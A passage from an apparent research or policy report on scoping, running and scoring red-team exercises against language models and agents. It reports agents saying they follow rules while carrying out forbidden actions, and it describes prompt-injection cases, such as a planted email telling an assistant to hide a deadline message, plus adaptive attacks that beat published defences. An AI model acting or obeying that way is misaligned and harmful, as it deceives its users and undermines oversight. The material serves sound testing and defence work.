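| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

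The averages for detail combine opposite trends. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, at 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a heavily guarded topic such as ricin triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model they attacked, success for physical harm was 13.9% with the vaguest instructions and about 5% with the others. A team told to find ricin recipes could therefore make the same model look safer than a team told to find any kind of physical harm.

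The findings on examples and definitions are less certain. These features came with the five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between the sets may explain the results. The simulation also had no human testers, who may react differently to the instructions. But the main patterns held when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used one as the target.

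Feffer and colleagues also found that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, while a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, increases of these sizes would bring the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. Some of the difference between harms probably comes from the models rather than the wording, since developers guard against some harms more carefully than others.

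A short list of findings can therefore reflect the red team's instructions as well as the model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model leaks personal data. If it does, a team looking for leaks has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, while a team looking for weapons advice has a 5% chance. If the privacy team finds no leak, the probability of a flaw drops to about 17%. If the weapons team finds none, it drops only to about 49%. Yet both teams could truthfully report that they found no privacy problems. Feffer and colleagues want developers to disclose their instructions, or at least to describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the full text would help attackers.

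### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on models and neglect the software, people and organisations around them. They propose testing the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During design, it would consider whether users might rely too much on the system. During maintenance, it would check whether frequent false alarms were leading staff to ignore real ones, and at retirement it would look for personal data in old backups. A team that only sends prompts to the model would miss these last two problems.

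A model's resistance to attack can also depend on the environment it operates in. In prompt injection results from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that tested only the coding environment would have missed this vulnerability.

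The application around a model can also make it safer. Anthropic's apps put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. Anthropic reported that changes to this prompt had largely fixed weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5's handling of child safety, though it still planned to address them in training. A business that connects to the model directly and writes its own system prompt can't assume it has the same protection.

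Testing the model alone still has practical advantages. A team can send the same prompts to a fixed version of the model, repeat the test later and compare the result with another model's. It can also start before any product exists, which matters for a general-purpose model that may end up in thousands of products its developer never sees. Majumdar and colleagues accept that tests of models and systems complement each other, and that testing a model can reveal risks before the model reaches users. They concede that their proposal requires tools that nobody has built and cooperation across an organisation, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI.

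Repeatability is the weaker of these advantages, because researchers can also make some system tests repeatable. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models simulated tools for work in six regulated fields, such as finance and education. They ran each set-up three times and used fixed rules in code to detect forbidden actions, producing 17,420 results to analyse. Tests that depend on human behaviour, such as a tired employee ignoring an alarm, would be harder to script. The stronger advantage is that developers can test a model before a product exists, so guidance should ask for model tests during development and system tests before each product launches. Anthropic did both for its browser extension, measuring attacks on the model alone, the model with its old safeguards, and the model with improved ones.

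### A safe chatbot with access to email

Suppose a company red-teams a model as a chatbot and finds that it refuses nearly every harmful request. The company then connects the model to users' mailboxes so that it can read, sort and send messages. The company relies on the earlier test results because the model's weights haven't changed.

A model may refuse a harmful request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models, all smaller than today's frontier models, on 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a chat request, a similar request with tools available, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe action when tools were available, even without the added pressure. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt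 helped some models much more than others. The unsafe share fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an even larger gap, from no violations in chat to as many as 85% with tools.

Frontier models have shown a similar problem. In one case from Cartagena and Teixeira, a model retrieved and exported forbidden clinical data while replying that it had to follow data protection rules. All six of their models sometimes refused in words but carried out the forbidden action. Anyone grading only the written replies would have counted these cases as successes for the safeguards.

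The attacker may also be someone other than the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The assistant obeys, and the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

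This was one of 41 scenarios in a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the assistant's response within a conversation.

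Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested in its own software. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even a low rate matters for an assistant that reads email, because a stranger can send the same message to a million people.

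The next table shows how the company's scope could have missed or caught the problem.

| Decision | Scope that misses the problem | Scope that catches it or gives warning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model in a chat window | The assistant with its mailbox tools, permissions and filters |
| Harms | Dangerous text in a reply | Any action the user did not authorise, even if the reply hides it |
| Threat model | A malicious user | A malicious user, and a stranger who can send the user an email |
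| Stage | Before the model's release | Again before the mailbox connection launches and whenever its tools change |
| Baseline | What a user could find with a search engine | What the same email could do if the user read it without the assistant |
| Left out | No statement | "We did not test connected accounts" |

The object, the threat model and the definition of harm all have to be right. A team that tests the complete email assistant but considers only malicious users would type harmful requests and never plant a message. If the team did plant one but graded only the summary, it could still miss the hidden action. The definition of harm also has to mention the user's permission, since deleting an email is helpful when the user asked for it and harmful when a stranger did. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues for this reason that a refusal score can't measure an agent's safety.

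Retesting before the launch would also have given the team a chance to find the flaw. The baseline would have shown that the assistant created most of the danger, because a hidden instruction to mark another email as read has no effect on a person reading their own inbox. With a written exclusion, whoever approved the launch would have known that nobody had tested the mailbox.

### Security harms and social harms

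The best argument for a narrow focus on national security, like that of NIST's testing centre, is the severity of the potential harms. Some, such as an epidemic, cannot be undone, whereas a company can correct a chatbot that insults people. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harms leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

Expertise is also scarce. For threats to national security, Ee and colleagues recommend "adversary simulation", in which skilled teams may spend weeks or months pursuing a malicious goal. Ee and colleagues are unsure whether smaller or unintentional harms justify the resources this method requires. Few people know enough about pathogens to run such an exercise, and their time would be wasted on tests that don't need their expertise, such as checking a chatbot for rudeness.

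Civil-rights groups want a wider scope. In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations commented on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) notes that public agencies already use AI in housing, health care and the courts. It argues that the most important decision is what to measure, because even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if nobody included them in its scope. The groups want discriminatory output to count as "worst-case behavior" that evaluators must check for wherever civil-rights law applies. For example, a model might recommend different neighbourhoods to two home buyers with the same budget but different ethnic backgrounds.

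Who should choose the harms is also disputed. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whose interests red-teaming protects and who decides what counts as bad behaviour, and they object that the public usually gets to test only systems companies have already built. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice favours harms that are easy to measure, relevant to legal compliance or already controversial. If that is right, severity is only part of the reason some harms are chosen.

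The two kinds of testing compete for money and attention, but they often need different staff and methods. Testing for discrimination can mean sending thousands of ordinary requests that differ only in a name or an address. Testing for help with weapons requires specialists who behave like determined attackers. A large developer can do both, as Anthropic did when it tested its September 2026 models for help with biological weapons and hacking, tested them for political bias, and checked how they handle self-harm and elections.

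A government centre with a small team of weapons experts can reasonably specialise, as long as it doesn't present its results as a general verdict on safety. The developer of a general-purpose product has less excuse for a narrow scope, because its customers may use the model to screen tenants or summarise medical records. Some failures are both security flaws and privacy violations, such as an email assistant forwarding a user's private messages to a stranger.

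### Searching for harms nobody listed

Even a broad list of harms includes only those that someone has thought of. A team whose list covers only offensive chatbot replies, for example, would have no reason to test whether the system follows instructions planted in an email. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming as covering a system's entire "harm surface", but a team can't know how much of that surface its list has missed.

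Developers' published policies do little to address this problem. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on their commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming might uncover new risks, but no company described a process for finding them. The scores cover only these policies, and companies may do more in practice. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022.

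One remedy is to reserve part of each exercise for open-ended search. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 and its Bing chatbot, according to Ee and colleagues, twenty experts first explored the system freely. More than 50 experts then took part in a more structured round of weekly sprints to identify risks and decide which ones other teams should measure and reduce. Sinha and colleagues want threat models to reflect real attackers, but accept that speculative ones can help researchers discover new techniques.

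Open-ended search has its own weaknesses. Two teams may explore different things, which makes their results hard to compare, and a failure to find anything new is weak evidence that nothing is there. A company in a hurry could also describe a few hours of aimless prompting as exploration. The success of vague instructions in the simulation by Feffer and colleagues is not conclusive evidence for open-ended search, since even the vaguest version named a category of harm.

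Guidance could reduce these problems by recommending that a fixed share of the team's hours, perhaps a fifth, go to testing outside the list by people who didn't write it. They should record what they tried, including what failed. If they confirm a new harm, the developer should define it and add it to the list for the next exercise. The team would spend the remaining hours on the list, so the developer could compare those results with earlier ones.

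## Methods of attack and how much effort to require

Once a developer has set the scope of an exercise, it has to decide who or what will attack the model and how much effort to require. The choice of attacker matters because a virologist, a member of the public and an automated attack program could each spend an hour on the same model and find different flaws.

### Five ways to attack a model

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules, for example by presenting a harmful request as research for a novel. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads may imitate a message from the system's operator, or present a harmful action as a step the model must finish before it can help the user. Attackers can also switch languages or repeat the same prompt. In a 2026 exercise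 in Singapore, the same prompt failed on one try and extracted protected data on another, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency.

Domain experts can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. A biologist may notice that a procedure is missing a crucial step when an amateur would not. Ee and colleagues report that before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI hired 50 outside experts, who each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and earned about $100 an hour. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's Claude. But knowing about pathogens doesn't make someone good at getting past refusals, so a team of biologists may fail because the model is well protected or because they lack skill at jailbreaking.

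Large public exercises involve a wider range of people, each for less time. At DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 participants had 50 minutes each to attempt up to 21 tasks. The total was roughly 1,800 hours, within the range of 500 to 2,000 hours for OpenAI's experts, but no participant could pursue a promising idea for more than 50 minutes.

Paid competitions offer prizes for successful attacks, which attracts skilled attackers and gives them a reason to persist. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Gray Swan and partners, 2025) describes a one-month contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents based on 22 models and caused more than 60,000 policy violations. Competitions are good at finding tricks that work repeatedly, but they are less suited to harms that need a specialist's judgement, because organisers need a quick and clear way to decide who has won.

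Automated attackers are programs, often language models, that write an attack, score the response and revise the attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent, and says automation makes frequent, large-scale testing practical. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models used for scoring can be manipulated. An automated attacker may learn to fool the scoring model without getting anything harmful from the target.

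Ee and colleagues favour adversary simulation, in which a skilled team acts as a particular attacker, because it can show whether a model gives an attacker a practical advantage, not just whether it produces alarming text. In the RAND exercise from the previous section, for example, each team planned an attack based on one of four scenarios. But a team that follows one plan doesn't test most of the model's behaviour, and few developers could repeat such an exercise for every new version.

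A developer can combine these methods. Automated attackers could search widely, skilled jailbreakers could work on whatever the programs failed to break, and biologists could judge the answers.

### The Gray Swan competition

The prompt injection competition described in the previous section is one of the best-documented paid contests. Gray Swan ran it with CAISI, UK AISI and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. Of roughly 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded.

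The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't choose targets by reputation, and most models had 130 to 160 different attackers. This makes the comparison between models fairly convincing. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on an advanced science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that called software tools (4.8%) than against agents that operated a graphical interface (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

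A low attack success rate did not make a model safe. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and eventually broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off, so participants would probably have found more in a longer contest.

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that work on many models may exploit a weakness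 in how models follow instructions. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These figures may exaggerate how easily attacks carry over between models, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. They are also limited because the organisers asked companies to switch off the extra filters that normally screen messages, and generally tested models without extended reasoning. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Four of the five most widely applicable groups of attacks each came from a single person.

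Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents inside the software that customers use, which should better show how well complete products resist attack.

### What a broad public can test

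In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited members of the public for NIST's ARIA pilot. Any adult living in the United States could take part, and 457 people enrolled to attack three models in three scenarios. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that the whole pilot included seven applications from five organisations.

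NIST used harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. It told participants that spoilers represented private or dangerous information, while the meal planner represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. Participants could also succeed by making an application withhold information it should have given, so an application could not do well by refusing everything. Afterwards, NIST asked participants how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they needed, and whether they changed their strategy. Most red-teaming guidance would benefit from a similar questionnaire.

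A television spoiler, however, is an imperfect substitute for a dangerous secret. Developers put a lot of effort into training models to protect information about pathogens and have little reason to do the same for plot twists. Getting a spoiler out of a model is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would protect a laboratory procedure.

Singapore used public red-teaming to look for cultural stereotypes, which ordinary people can test for directly. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four models in English and in regional languages. The organisers told the experts to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335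 successful attempts from the in-person event. Of these, 86.1% took a single prompt, and 69.4% were in regional languages.

Both percentages call for some caution. The scoring system rewarded single prompts because IMDA wanted to turn them into automated tests later. The share in regional languages partly reflects which languages the participants knew best. Participants also tried different prompts on different models, so IMDA could not compare the models directly.

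The exercise still found problems that a typical company team would have missed. Questions that framed a stereotype positively, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective. Participants also knew local expressions that carry a stereotype, such as a Thai term for poor children that refers to temples. A red team in California would be unlikely to think of these, however much time it had.

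IMDA's next challenge, in January 2026, had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether applications would leak protected data. One participant needed 58 techniques and 1.09 hours to break an application in English, but the same application leaked its secret immediately in Khmer. IMDA staff said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that safeguards that seem strong in English can fail unnoticed in other languages.

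Public red-teaming is much less useful for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Most participants couldn't tell a working procedure from a plausible but wrong one, and they rarely have time for a long attack. It would also be reckless to give hundreds of strangers a version of the model without safeguards.

### Why known attacks understate the risk

The easiest way to red-team a model is to send it a fixed set of attacks that worked in the past. But real attackers can study a defence and change their approach.

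Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind. The researchers' automated search raised the rate above 95%, partly by presenting the harmful action as a necessary first step in carrying out the user's request. The reminder then made the model more likely to take that action. Against another defence, which trained the model on examples of attacks, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

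These were mostly research defences, and the attackers had a lot of computing power. A company may protect its products better. But the researchers also got past combinations of several filters, so adding more filters is not a complete defence.

The Gray Swan results from 2026 show the same problem in frontier models. A tester who tried only the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B against Claude Opus 4.5 would have measured a success rate of zero, although people who attacked Opus directly broke it in more than a third of the scenarios.

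The same issue affects claims of progress. Gray Swan tried its collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% worked, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but participants had designed some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. Only a new round of attacks designed for Gemini 3 Pro could show how much more robust it is.

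Fixed tests are still worth running. They can show that an old weakness has returned after an update, and a model that fails them clearly needs more work. But passing them shows only that the model can resist those particular attacks.

### What to require about effort

A developer's claim to have red-teamed a system means little unless the developer discloses how hard the attackers tried. The table gives illustrative figures for what guidance could require, using the email assistant from the previous section.

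| Condition | Statement that could mean almost anything | Statement a reader can assess |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | "Experienced testers" | "Two winners of prompt injection competitions and an email security engineer" |
| Hours | "Extensive testing" | "120 hours each over four weeks" |
| Number of queries | "Thousands of prompts" | "6,000 attempts by people and 200,000 by a program" |
| Freedom to adapt | "Tested against known attacks" | "Testers saw each response and could revise their attacks" |
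| Knowledge of the defences | No statement | "Testers had a full description of the filters" |
| Stopping rule | "Until we were satisfied" | "All planned hours, extended if a new type of failure appeared in the last 20" |

Skill matters because a few people find many of the most useful attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison dates from October 2025, and the models that power automated attackers have since improved, so guidance should not assume that people will still do better.

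The time limit can affect whether testers find a flaw. The participant who broke the English application in Singapore needed about 65 minutes. If the organisers had allowed only 50 minutes, as at DEF CON, they might have concluded that the application was secure.

The number of queries matters for a similar reason. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the overall rate for Claude Opus 4.5. If the attempts are independent, a team that makes 100 of them has only a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, while a team that makes 600 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others. But a team that reports no successes after 100 attempts has not ruled out a 0.5% success rate. Ee and colleagues point out that companies often limit how fast outsiders can send requests and could lift these limits for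 red teams.

Knowing how a defence works can also make attacks more successful. One of the 12 defences runs the model twice, the second time with a different task, and looks for suspicious similarities. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95% with full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Some real attackers will have this information too, because employees leave, researchers publish papers, and attackers can work out a good deal by trial and error.

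A deeper disagreement concerns how much computing power to give the attackers. Nasr and colleagues don't want an artificial limit, because their aim is to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In its draft on misuse, NIST instead asks developers to match a relevant attacker or compensate for the difference. NIST's approach is better suited to deciding whether to release a model, because a safeguard that delays a beginner for six months has some value even if a well-funded team could break it in a day. But developers can easily underestimate attackers, so they should let the red team continue beyond the expected level of effort. They should also report how much effort each success took, so that readers can apply their own assumptions about the attacker.

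The developer should also set the stopping rule before testing starts. Otherwise, it could end the exercise after a quiet week and report that the team had found nothing new. A team that stops at its first success learns that the model can fail, but not whether other attacks would cause the same failure.

### Whether the rules would become outdated

The main objection to detailed rules is that methods of attack change quickly. Ee and colleagues argue that standards for dangerous capabilities should specify the outcomes to evaluate, not the methods for eliciting them, because rigid methods may soon become obsolete. They are right about techniques, since a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might never have required anyone to plant instructions in an email. Developers could also train their models against the specific attacks on a compulsory list, which is the same weakness that fixed tests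 have.

Requirements about effort can go out of date too. If guidance required 200 hours of testing, a developer could hire ten novices for 20 hours each and learn very little. A minimum number of queries is even easier to meet, since a program can send thousands of weak prompts overnight.

These are good reasons not to rely on any single number, but they don't justify leaving effort out of the guidance. Ee and colleagues themselves want NIST to set minimum standards for the time, money and computing power that outside evaluators receive. The six conditions in the table don't depend on a particular technique, so they would also apply to new kinds of attack. NIST could put them in the main text of its guidance and keep any minimum figures in an annex updated every year.

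Guidance could also ask for evidence that the red team could find weaknesses. The low success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is informative because people in the same competition broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. A developer could have its team attack an older model with known weaknesses, under the same conditions and without telling the team what the weaknesses are. If the team missed most of them, its failure to break the new model would be weak evidence of safety. The ten novices would probably fail this check regardless of how many hours they worked.

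Cost is a poor excuse for a frontier developer to skimp on red-teaming, though it is a reasonable concern for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. At the rates Ee and colleagues report, OpenAI's 50 outside experts would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees, and Gray Swan's prize fund was $40,000. Simulating a determined attacker for several months would cost much more, so guidance should require it only where the potential harm is severe enough to justify the expense.

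## Counting successful attacks and reporting results

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or goals judged to have succeeded under stated conditions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported such a rate. But two teams can report very different rates for the same attacks.

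### Attempts, goals and attackers

Suppose 12 people attack the email assistant from the earlier sections. They have 40 goals, such as making it hide a message about a deadline, and each person tries each goal 10 times. Of the 4,800 attempts, 24 succeed.

| Unit | Successes | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 24 of 4,800 | 0.5% | How often a single attempt works |
| Goal | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | How many of the harms this group can cause |
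| Attacker | 5 of 12 | 42% | How many people cause some harm within 400 attempts |

All three rates are correct, and a company that wants to look good will quote the lowest. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many people would fall victim to a mass email. If a single success could be disastrous, as with help in making a weapon, the rate per goal is more relevant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, although published jailbreak rates generally count goals.

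An attack's success rate per goal depends heavily on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two jailbreak methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B, and reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The 31% came from one response per goal. For the 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses per goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. Even if each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of at least one harmful response among 392. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

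Repeating a request can work about as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, without a jailbreak, at a setting that made the responses more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

### Many tries, or no successes

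If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With a 0.2% chance per attempt and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 86%.

The same reasoning helps when a team has no successes to report. Suppose all 300 of its attempts fail. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05 gives about 1%, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same answer. The team can reasonably conclude that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were 0.2%, the team would have a 55% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker with 1,000 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

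Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. They aren't when people learn from their mistakes, when a developer suspends an account after 50 suspicious requests, or when the attempts are too similar. If the 300 failures were 30 rewordings of each of 10 ideas, and rewording made little difference, the team made only about 10 independent attempts. The upper bound would then be about 26%.

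Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose one goal in ten has a 2% chance of success per attempt and the others have none. The average chance is still 0.2%, but after 1,000 attempts at each goal, the attacker will achieve about 10% of the goals, rather than the 86% expected if every goal had a 0.2% chance.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a way to allow for these differences. They ran three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate produced an average error of 12 percentage points. One weakness is that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts gets a predicted chance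 of zero, however many more follow.

Their alternative assumes that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The predicted success rate after N attempts is:

1 − (1 − R)(n/N)<sup>α</sup>

Here R is the share of requests that succeeded within the first n attempts, and α describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 80% will succeed within 1,000. The method's average error was 1.7 percentage points. The method still assumes that repeated attempts at one request are independent, so it is better suited to a program that keeps trying variations than to a person who learns from earlier attempts.

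The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program trained to write attacks succeeded more often on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitalisation. The random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained program. Guidance should therefore call for success rates at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

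### How the judge changes the rate

A person or a program, called the judge, has to decide whether each attack worked. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it identifies as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it identifies as failures.

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The team reports a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, and most of the successes it counted are false alarms.

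A team that knows how often its judge makes mistakes can correct the result. The false alarm rate here is 5%, or 100% minus the specificity. Rearranging a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In this case, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%.

But when successes are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If the team wrongly put specificity at 96%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.1%, and at 94% it would get 0.8%. The team therefore needs a good estimate of specificity from responses that people have labelled. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free tool that can make this kind of correction, and cites evidence that the method performs poorly with very few labels. When the judge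 flags only a few dozen responses, it may be easier for people to check them all, along with a random sample of the rest.

Automated judges disagree a good deal about which attacks succeeded. Wan and colleagues gave eight of them the same 1,040 responses from an attack on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled every response and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failures. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had found, so the judges disagreed most about the responses that determined the success rate.

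The judges disagreed partly about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody. One of the eight judges counted any response without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack, so it would also count a harmless joke.

Other differences were mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looked only at the response, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and counted 45 failed attacks as successes. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall rate of 5.6% was close to the researcher's 4.6%. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

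The choice of judge affected which model looked safer. One judge gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The scoring cutoff also changed the success rate. For a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The experiment used English requests from a single dataset, and one person supplied the human labels, so the exact error rates may not apply to other tests. But the basic problem is common. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

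AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong. The judges were small models and some tests used only ten prompts, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. A report should still give the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts required.

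### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates should estimate comparable things. Red-teaming studies often fail this condition by allowing one attack more tries than another, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. To avoid this, researchers should define what counts as success, which goals are relevant, and what resources the attacker has.

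The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each test measures what it is supposed to. A well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of them would clearly do so, which means a model that answers the other nine is not necessarily unsafe.

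Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. If it tends to miss successes for one model and raise false alarms for the other, it may report success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case where one judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another put it at 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, each type of attack.

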